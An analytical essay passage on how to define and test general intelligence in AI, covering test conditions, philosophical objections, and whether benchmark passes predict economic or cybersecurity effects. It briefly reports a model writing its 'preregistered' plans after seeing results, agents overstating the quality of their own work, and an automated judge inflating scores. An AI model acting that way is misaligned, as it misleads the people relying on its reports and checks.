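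The evidence on long jobs is still thin. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of realistic work in 11 fields with a limit of eight hours per task. Most models ran in their own companies' harnesses, so the test came close to measuring whole products. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters caused some of the failures. The totals don't show how many of the others came from forgetting, and the eight-hour limit is much shorter than four weeks.

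Google makes a more impressive claim for its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*, the Chrome team used it to separate the browser's core webpage code from an old folder of about six million lines, and finished months of work in weeks. But Google is describing its own product, and the human engineers who also worked on the project may have supplied much of the long-term memory.

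Examiners should count saved notes as part of the system if the system itself decides what to write and when to look things up. A system that did the four-week job as well as a competent adult, including the part about the dates, would have the memory the job requires, even if it kept that memory in a file. The bare model's score is still useful because it helps predict what will go wrong when the notes are incomplete.

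### Conditions that a threshold should state

To settle in advance what counts as a pass, the people who set a threshold need to specify at least six things:

- **Permitted tools.** They should list the tools and exclude any that contain strategies for the test. ARC Prize now leaves tools such as code and web search switched off unless it declares otherwise. Its competition on the website Kaggle is stricter still. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that entries there play undisclosed games without any network access, which rules out models that run only on a company's own servers.
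- **Stored state.** They should say what the system may keep between moves and between tasks, and who may write it. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that a small Google model's score on the public games rose from 37% to 96% when it received notes from GPT-5.6. With those notes, the games were no longer unfamiliar.
- **Cost and time.** ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers between $13 and $18. A limit on moves doesn't limit thinking time, so that needs a separate rule.
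- **Number of attempts.** ARC Prize runs each setting once and doesn't average. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six runs at different levels of effort, and the lowest was 96.7%. That hardly matters for a threshold of 90%, but it would decide one of 99%. Developers should choose the setting before they see any results.
- **Unseen questions.** Keeping the questions private prevents simple contamination, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 knew which number stood for which colour in an earlier version of the test, although the prompt never mentioned it. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Examiners therefore need new kinds of question as well as new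 questions.
- **The human baseline.** People should take the test under the same conditions. If the system can save notes, they should have pencil and paper, and if it can run code, some of them should be programmers with a computer. The results should include everyone who tried, because a median that leaves out the people who gave up makes adults look better than they are.

For ARC-AGI-3, a complete threshold might require a system to match the average adult's score on 55 new games, in one run, with settings chosen in advance. The system could use a general-purpose harness that keeps its reasoning during a game, but it would start each game without notes from earlier ones. It would also have to stay within a fixed cost per game. If Astra did as well on the new games as it did in September with the Provider Adapter, it would probably pass with a limit of $500 per game and fail with $50.

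## Whether these abilities are necessary or sufficient for general intelligence

Suppose examiners settle the tools, the cost and everything else, and a system then fails one test out of ten. It may still be generally intelligent, as many people with a serious weakness are. Another system might pass all ten and still lack something important. Definitions like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues rule out both possibilities, by an argument with four premises:

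1. People are the one agreed example of general intelligence.
2. Psychologists have mapped the abilities that make up human intelligence.
3. A system that lacks one of these abilities isn't general in the sense that people are.
4. A system that matches educated adults on tests of all the abilities is generally intelligent.

An objection defeats such a definition if it shows that the definition misclassifies some system no matter how carefully examiners choose the tests. Other objections only limit the definition, by showing that passing or failing means less than people think.

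### People as the standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*) doubt that people are the right standard for general intelligence. Apes can't spell, but they presumably have general intelligence too. People have a very small working memory compared with a computer, do arithmetic slowly and find abstract logic difficult. A list based on human abilities therefore favours whatever people happen to do well.

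This limits the definition but doesn't refute it. If AGI means AI with the breadth and skill of human thinking, the human standard is part of the meaning. But a machine that fails to meet it may still be intelligent in a way nobody thought to list.

Psychologists mapped human abilities by factor analysis, which can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts a box over it, so adults' scores on a test of this would barely differ, and no factor would appear. The map can therefore leave out abilities that nearly all adults share, and a machine may lack them. Hendrycks and colleagues fill part of this gap by testing for hallucinations, which designers of ordinary intelligence tests have little reason to measure.

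### People who lack one of the abilities

A woman blind from birth would get almost no points for visual processing, so she could score at most about 90 out of 100 on the ten-ability list. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The same is true of people who can't do arithmetic or who are wildly overconfident. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about what intelligence requires.

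Defenders of the definition can reply that it describes a complete set of abilities. A blind lawyer is as intelligent as a sighted one but can't do everything a sighted one can, and AGI in their sense requires the full range. This answers the objection, but they then have to admit that a machine could be generally intelligent and still fail their test.

H.M. stayed intelligent after an operation left him unable to form lasting new memories, but he had formed memories normally for 27 years before it. He was also unable to do most jobs and needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A language model gets its knowledge from training, so it may not need to remember last week to reason well. It would still have H.M.'s difficulty with any job too long for its context window, unless its notes were good enough.

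A machine might also achieve the same results by other means. This is an objection to a definition of general intelligence that requires a particular mechanism, such as weights that keep changing, but not to one that requires only the ability to remember, since a system could do that by keeping notes.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

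Chen and colleagues judged the models as we judge other people, by accumulating evidence instead of relying on one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, and the next is expert work, such as solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought leading models had reached the first two. Other researchers in San Diego had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual people.

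Chen and colleagues answered complaints about missing abilities mostly with examples, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes:

- Language models make things up, but people also have false memories and often state them confidently.
- Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.
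- Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
- Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous found these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet attributes questions about bodies to anthropocentric bias. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, an alien who communicates only by radio lacks an ability that the definition requires. Will Conner made the related point that such an alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

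Each person in these examples also lacked only one ability. Hawking could barely move, but he remembered his colleagues and chose which problems to work on. H.M. couldn't remember the people he worked with, but he could walk, draw and decide what to do next. No human example shows that a mind could lack a body, lasting memory and its own goals all at once and still do almost everything people do.

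Another commenter on Daily Nous, David Duffy, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and thought such deficits were compatible with general intelligence. He may well be right, and Chen and colleagues make a good case that intelligence doesn't require every ability on the list. But their own standard requires breadth, and their examples don't show that the models met it.

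Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the comment weakens the meaning of AGI, which used to require flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They also list what the models lacked, including persistent goals, competence at long tasks, and independence from the people who set up and corrected their work. Their objection about long tasks is now much weaker, since agents can work for hours without help.

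### Whether a pass is enough

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replied to the comment with an old thought experiment about a table that lists a suitable answer to every possible message. The table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. It would have to be absurdly large, since an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example only has to show that something could give good answers without being intelligent.

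He is right, and the example refutes any definition of intelligence as passing the test. Examiners can still rely on the weaker claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody can build the table, so a machine that answers thousands of new questions must work some other way.

Maudlin argues, more practically, that we should also use what we know about where the answers came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would look more closely after learning that many people were making convincing imitations. Examiners have a similar reason to be careful when companies train models on material resembling the tests.

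Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we don't fully understand how human minds work. He says we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without any intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

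This condition is too strong because no machine could meet it. A machine's mechanism always accounts for what the machine does. People would fail the condition too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. Knowing that a developer trained a model to predict text explains less than Vannacci suggests. Similarly, evolution shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, but that doesn't explain how someone solves an equation. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

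Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even if the text included a warning about the uncertainty.

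Scoring only the verdicts would not have revealed this difference, but testing calibration would have. Examiners should therefore measure the same ability in several ways, using cases chosen to distinguish a good judge from a good imitation. A definition based on tests can still hold even if this kind of objection defeats a particular test.

### Why human test scores correlate

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests, even about abilities those tests don't measure, because scores on different tests correlate. If two tests have a correlation of r and someone scores z standard deviations above average on one, the best guess is that they will score r × z standard deviations above average on the other. For example, if vocabulary and puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on vocabulary (about the top 2%) will probably be about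 one standard deviation above average on puzzles (roughly the top 16%).

The newsletter Notes from the Circus describes two explanations for why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that all mental work draws on one common function, and the statistical factor he found became known as g. In 2006 Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that the scores can be correlated without such a function if separate abilities help each other develop. For example, a girl who reads well learns more words, which further improves her reading and helps her learn more mathematics from books.

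Neither explanation necessarily applies to a machine. A machine may have no common function of the kind Spearman proposed, and its abilities may not help each other develop as a child's do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that success at IQ-test puzzles correlates with a broader set of abilities in at most one species, humans. Language models can already score above the human average on such tests, but few people take that as proof of AGI.

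David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. A general factor fitted the results, and larger models tended to score higher on it. An earlier study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

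These results don't make it safe to infer a model's untested abilities from its tested ones. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests were in areas where models already differed from each other. If every model scores zero for storing new memories, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. GPT-5's zero for memory is therefore consistent with mathematics and reading scores that rise together across models. The correlations may also arise because spending more on training usually improves a model's scores on every written test, whether or not the model has anything like g.

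Examiners therefore have to test each ability the definition requires. They can't substitute a short test for a long one, as psychologists often do with people. They also need evidence that an item measures the same thing in people and machines, for instance that the items people find hardest are also the hardest for machines.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He took AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and concluded that the model was "almost" there. Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and didn't have people do the same tasks for comparison.

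Much of Fable's work impressed Mollick. From a single prompt, Fable worked out how to control a tiny keyboard that has no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

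Mollick found the remaining weaknesses hard to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which the reader rang bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

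Mollick also asked Fable for an original research paper. Fable found that registrations of new companies in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, but that several later signs of business activity showed no comparable rise. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

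At least one of the failures was simple. Mollick had told Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Mollick adds that no human has fully checked the paper, so it may contain ordinary mistakes too.

If a model can write correctly and reason well but can't tell that its work is dull or far too long, tests of common sense, precision and memory leave out something that experts need. The trials are weaker evidence against a standard based on educated adults, because many educated adults also write dull courses and overlong papers. Mollick wasn't always sure whether he had found a weakness in Fable, a difference in taste or a fault in his own instructions.

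### Learning, science and bodies

Chollet would object to the list for a different reason, since he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chen and colleagues answer this view with the example of a chess master. The example works for chess, because two players of equal strength are equally good however long they took to learn, but it works less well for general intelligence, which includes the ability to learn new skills. In a working life of 50 years, someone who needs ten years to master each skill can master five, while someone who needs one year can master 50.

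Language models avoid part of this problem because a developer can train one on thousands of skills at once. But they need far more examples than people do. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions. Slow learning hurts performance most where examples are scarce, as in a new job or an unfamiliar game.

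Julian Togelius found that people still learned unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model, according to NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*. GPT-6 Astra later completed the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, which shows that a model can learn quickly during a task even if its training was very inefficient. Chollet's objection rules out any definition that counts only existing knowledge. A list of abilities can avoid this objection by including tests of learning, as Burnell and colleagues' framework does.

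In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". This idea is appealing because a scientist has to combine many abilities on problems that nobody has solved. A system could get full marks on ten separate tests and still be unable to decide which question is worth asking. Fable's paper is a small example of the kind of work Bennett has in mind, since the model chose the question and found the data, though it couldn't determine when to stop.

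As a threshold, however, Bennett's definition excludes most people, even though people are supposed to be the standard. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) sets an even higher threshold when it asks what about human minds made it possible to invent quantum mechanics, which almost nobody could have done. Passing tests like these could establish that a system is exceptionally intelligent, but failing them would be weak evidence that it falls short of an ordinary adult.

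Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that human intelligence seems to be a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. She doubts that anyone can separate thinking from the rest of a person. For example, a nurse who calms a frightened child uses knowledge, touch, tone of voice and a guess about what the child is afraid of, and it would be hard to say which part of this is cognitive and which is physical or social.

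Text may also leave out much of what people know about each other. According to a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested reason is that models learn from written judgments, and judges don't write down everything that influences them.

Mitchell's objection limits what a purely cognitive definition covers, because a system that meets such a definition hasn't shown that it could do the nurse's job. The objection would be more serious if reasoning itself depended on having a body or feelings. But in that case, machines without them should fail good tests of reasoning, so the definition would still correctly exclude them.

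### Intelligence as a single quantity

Other critics deny that one system can have more intelligence than another. Notes from the Circus points out that an IQ score only compares a person with a reference group. The scale has no zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

The most careful attempt to do better came from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent π by how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

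Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and no language is uniquely correct. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that changing the language can move the formula's top-ranked agent close to the bottom of the ranking, and an agent that does nothing close to the top.

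Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. They describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and see no neutral way to weigh all the goals and environments. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. They argue that a silly mistake doesn't by itself disprove general intelligence, just as a high score on one kind of test doesn't prove it. Mitchell also writes about such mistakes, and how they persist as systems improve, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

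These arguments refute the idea that a score of 57% measures how much general intelligence a system has, but they don't rule out a threshold, which only has to separate systems that meet it from those that don't. A driving test doesn't measure a single quantity either. Examiners decide which manoeuvres matter on the road, and a candidate who parks perfectly but ignores red lights fails. No theory of intelligence will settle which abilities AGI requires, so people who set a threshold have to choose the abilities and justify their choice by what they want to use the result for.

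## Whether passing the tests predicts transformative effects

Many people who ask when AGI will arrive mainly want to know when AI will change the world. The date a system passes the tests may be a poor guide to this, because large effects could begin before any system passes, or little could happen for years after one does. Both problems could arise with the same tests, since AI might enable cyberattacks before any system passes but not change office work until years afterward.

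Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their score avoids these errors. Besides AI that could conduct major cyberattacks or do all of AI research, they define other kinds that could arrive before or after AGI. A "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and a "Replacement AI" could do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people can.

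### Effects that come before a pass

Cyberattacks are the clearest example so far. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI had tested Astra, without its usual safeguards, on turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI mentions a concern that models may have seen some of these flaws before, which could have raised the scores.

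A model doesn't need a good memory to be dangerous in this way if it can finish an attack in one session or keep notes. It doesn't need to be reliable either. Suppose a model breaks into a system on only 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries. An attacker needs only one of k attempts to succeed (a high pass@k), while an employer usually needs all of them to succeed (a high pass^k). A threshold that requires reliability will therefore tend to be met only after models are already useful to attackers.

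AI systems could also automate AI research before any of them passes the tests, but the evidence for this is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

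There is also no clear sign that AI progress has sped up in response. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one index. In a September 2026 note, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If Claude's growing role had greatly accelerated research, the best score would probably be rising faster by now, although the effect may take longer to appear. OpenAI's classification of Astra is much better evidence that a threshold can come too late.

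### A pass that comes before the effects

To see whether high scores lead to automation, researchers have started to test AI systems on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that professionals wrote to resemble their own work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers completed for clients on the website Upwork. Epoch's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives the newest results for the index.

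| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | Experts judge it at least as good as the professional's |
| Best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |

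A score of 74% on GDPval does not mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those 44 occupations. If it could, many of the people in them would already have lost their jobs or be doing very different ones. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with complete instructions, that the necessary information is either in the supplied files or on the web, and that the system submits its work only once. An office worker often has to find out what a client wants, pick the right file from several versions, and revise the work after a meeting. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring systems to change jobs before replacing them, as has happened in programming, where people now spend more time delegating and checking.

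Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is more realistic because clients paid for the projects, but it excludes physical work, anything that requires talking to the client, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. It also favours pictures, video and sound, because human judges have to be able to inspect the results. A score of 100% would therefore not mean that AI could do all remote work.

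The best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months. Some of the increase probably came from better testing conditions rather than better models. In the first tests, agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and $150, and a second agent criticised its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The improvement is still real, because a customer could use the same methods.

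Even a 15.8% success rate may not save a client much money. The average project cost about $630. If a client tries the agent first and pays a freelancer whenever it fails, the client saves an average of about $100 per project in freelancer fees (15.8% of $630), assuming the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. This is worthwhile only if each attempt costs less than $100, including the value of the client's time spent checking the work.

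Firms report similarly modest gains. *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Such surveys depend on what managers believe, and profits may take time to respond. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for freelance projects related to AI. This suggests that AI is creating some kinds of freelance work, though the study comes from a company that sells AI.

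### How a weak link limits output

Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on each report, five analysing data and five interviewing the client's staff. If an AI system does the analysis instantly, each report still takes five hours of interviewing. The consultant can now write twice as many reports, but improving the analysis further won't raise that number.

Economists call tasks complements when each makes the others more valuable. In the strong case, every task is necessary, and extra work on one can't make up for missing work on another. Let s_i be the share of working time that task i originally takes, and x_i the number of times faster it becomes. Output is then multiplied by

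1 / Σ(s_i / x_i)

For the consultant, the analysis adds almost nothing to the sum and the interviews add 0.5, so output doubles. The table shows the results for other cases, assuming the remaining tasks take as long as before.

| Share of work that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

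The last column shows the best reason to care about missing abilities. A system that can do 90% of the work at unlimited speed multiplies output by ten, and one that can do 99% multiplies it by 100. If the remaining 10% requires remembering last month's decisions, adding that memory would raise output more than any further improvement in mathematics. The last few tasks hardly matter if the system only doubles people's speed.

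By the same formula, if the 26% of research work that Anthropic says Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't by itself make years of progress happen in months.

Software companies may already have a weak link. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The formula gives this result if programmers coded 2.8 times as fast and coding had been about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Other explanations are possible, such as programmers writing more code than they need.

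The formula is probably too pessimistic over longer periods because people can reorganise their work. The consultant might sell analyses without interviews, or replace the interviews with a questionnaire that the AI system can run. The formula may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the consultant can use all the time saved and that clients want twice as many reports.

### Why 90% of the abilities isn't 90% of the work

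A score of 90% on a list of abilities doesn't tell us what share of tasks a system can do, so it isn't enough to place the system in the second row of that table. Suppose a system has nine of ten abilities and completely lacks the tenth. If every task requires five of the ten, chosen at random, half of all tasks will require the missing one. The system can do the other half, so output would at most double. If every task requires the missing ability, the system can't complete any of them by itself.

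Real tasks don't draw on abilities at random, and systems often have an ability in part. But GPT-5's results show how large the gap between test scores and performance on real work can be. It scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures are accurate. Many of the index's projects required professional-looking work, and GPT-5 earned only 4 of the list's 10 points for visual processing. The index is also strict, since it counts an almost acceptable video as a failure.

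To go from abilities to tasks, someone has to find out which abilities each task requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to do this in four steps:

1. Two language models rated about 19,500 questions from existing tests for how much each demanded of abilities such as planning or language.
2. The researchers estimated each AI system's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. Failing mostly on questions that demand a lot of planning suggests a weakness in planning.
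3. A group of 410 employees picked the five most important activities in their jobs, from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.
4. The researchers combined the two sets of results into a score for how well each system suits each activity.

Employees gave the most weight to planning, language and three kinds of memory: working memory, knowledge of facts, and knowledge of how to do things. These mattered in nearly every activity, from solving problems to building rapport with customers. Employees gave less weight to memory for particular events, such as a meeting, which is some evidence that an office assistant needs it less than the ability to learn procedures.

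The six AI systems were strongest on factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest on planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. Employees rarely chose object permanence. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people don't notice using such abilities, so a job description can easily leave out common sense that a machine lacks.

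The study shows what work requires better than it predicts which work AI will take over. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored as the most suitable system for all 18 activities, so ranking the systems by a single overall score would have put the same one first. The employees also rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demands, so a surgeon and a shop assistant might both give planning 20 points even if the surgeon's work demands more of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a way to choose tasks for a trial, not as probabilities of success, and haven't yet checked them against what happens when firms use the systems.

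The researchers used mostly text-based tests and ran the models without the notes and tools that real products have. They also had to drop prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, because the two models that rated the questions disagreed about which questions required it. A system could therefore have done well in this study and still be a poor assistant because it forgets, for example, to send an invoice on Friday.

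### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further and argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion made the Manhattan Project's success undeniable, and the effects on war and politics followed quickly. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment of arrival and no immediate impact.

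Their main economic argument is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it transformed the economy because it continued for decades. In slides for the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from its use in products and the gradual spread of those products. A capability test measures only what the invention can do.

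Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves set tasks, from its power to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. For example, an AI system might know how to run a medical trial, but it can't replace a researcher if society never lets it experiment on people by itself. They conclude that OpenAI's economic definition of AGI describes the state of the world as much as the machine, and that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, from its effects.

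They accept that AI may transform some things long before it matches people in every way. Their argument therefore allows that the threshold could come too late as well as too early, and both possibilities are reasons not to plan around the moment a system passes. Events in September 2026 partly support them. Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived gave firms and governments nothing definite to act on, whereas the Critical classification, which covered one kind of danger, came with limits on who could use Astra's full cyber abilities.

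The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals, schools and most offices. It is less convincing where one user can have a large effect. A criminal group can use a new model for an attack without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A laboratory that automates its own research needs to reorganise only itself. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such research would lead to runaway progress, since it would still need data, computing power and time in the real world. But they admit they could be wrong, and recommend systems to give early warning of runaway progress.

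*Is “AI as normal technology” a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the future Narayanan describes isn't very normal. It discusses an interview in which he seems to foresee AI that could advise company heads on most of their big decisions, and argues that such a system would be AGI, or close to it. If so, Narayanan and people who expect AGI soon may disagree more about how fast AI will change everything else than about what it will be able to do.

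Forecasters still need an agreed threshold to compare their predictions. Khoja and Hiscott contrast two forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, while Jack Clark of Anthropic expected AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027. Khoja and Hiscott claim that the ten-ability list gives people a common starting point for comparing the two, though not that it captures exactly what either man means. Even a rough threshold is more useful than waiting decades to see whether the economy has changed enough to call the technology AGI.

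Forecasters can keep the marker and still take Kapoor and Narayanan seriously by separately estimating when a system will pass the tests and how likely a large effect, such as a doubling of the rate of economic growth, is within, say, five years of a pass. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 but slow adoption would give an early date and a low probability. Both estimates can be checked later, which makes them better forecasts than a single date for AGI that readers take to mean a transformed world.

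### Which tests are the best guide to effects

Written tests of common sense have been poor predictors of economic effects. GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense in 2023, and most jobs changed little. Tests of whether a system keeps applying common sense to what it sees may be more useful. Scale AI examined failed projects at the launch of the Remote Labor Index and found that 14.8% contained inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to another. Even a human designer who drew the house badly would know that every view had to show the same house.

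Precision over long tasks is a better guide to software work, where METR's time horizons have grown along with what programmers delegate to models, but it doesn't predict performance on other work well. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that take people longer. Models could finish in minutes some art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

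Calibration may matter more for paid work than its small place in most definitions of AGI suggests. The Center for AI Safety found that agents usually overestimated the quality of their own work, and that adding a critic improved the work. When asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking image from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% that human judges gave it. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger but less predictable one.

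Long-term memory probably explains few of the failures on either test of paid work, since the systems receive the instructions and files they need at the start. Fable 5 still failed about 84% of its freelance projects, which is evidence against memory being the main obstacle to short, self-contained work. Patel's argument about learning on the job applies to longer employment, where a worker has to improve over months. Memory is therefore the most promising of the three abilities for predicting when AI will move from doing projects to holding jobs, but nobody has shown yet that it does.

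The most common problem when the index launched was poor quality, which none of the abilities accounts for. Scale AI found poor quality, such as childlike drawings and amateurish 3D models, in 45.6% of the failed projects. Incomplete work affected 35.7% and faulty files 17.6%, and some projects had more than one problem. A more careful agent might have noticed a missing or empty file, but a system could still design an ugly ring after passing every test of memory, precision and common sense.

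Direct tests of work are better than tests of any of these abilities for predicting automation over the next few years, because a forecaster doesn't have to guess which abilities the work requires. They are also slow and expensive, since experts have to open and inspect each result. The automated judge put the models in roughly the right order, so it could help to track progress between human evaluations, but its scores were far too high to be used for deciding whether a model had passed. When a system fails a project, the score alone doesn't show whether better vision, more care or a better memory would have helped. Ability tests are more useful for working that out and for judging whether the next generation of models is likely to fix the problem.

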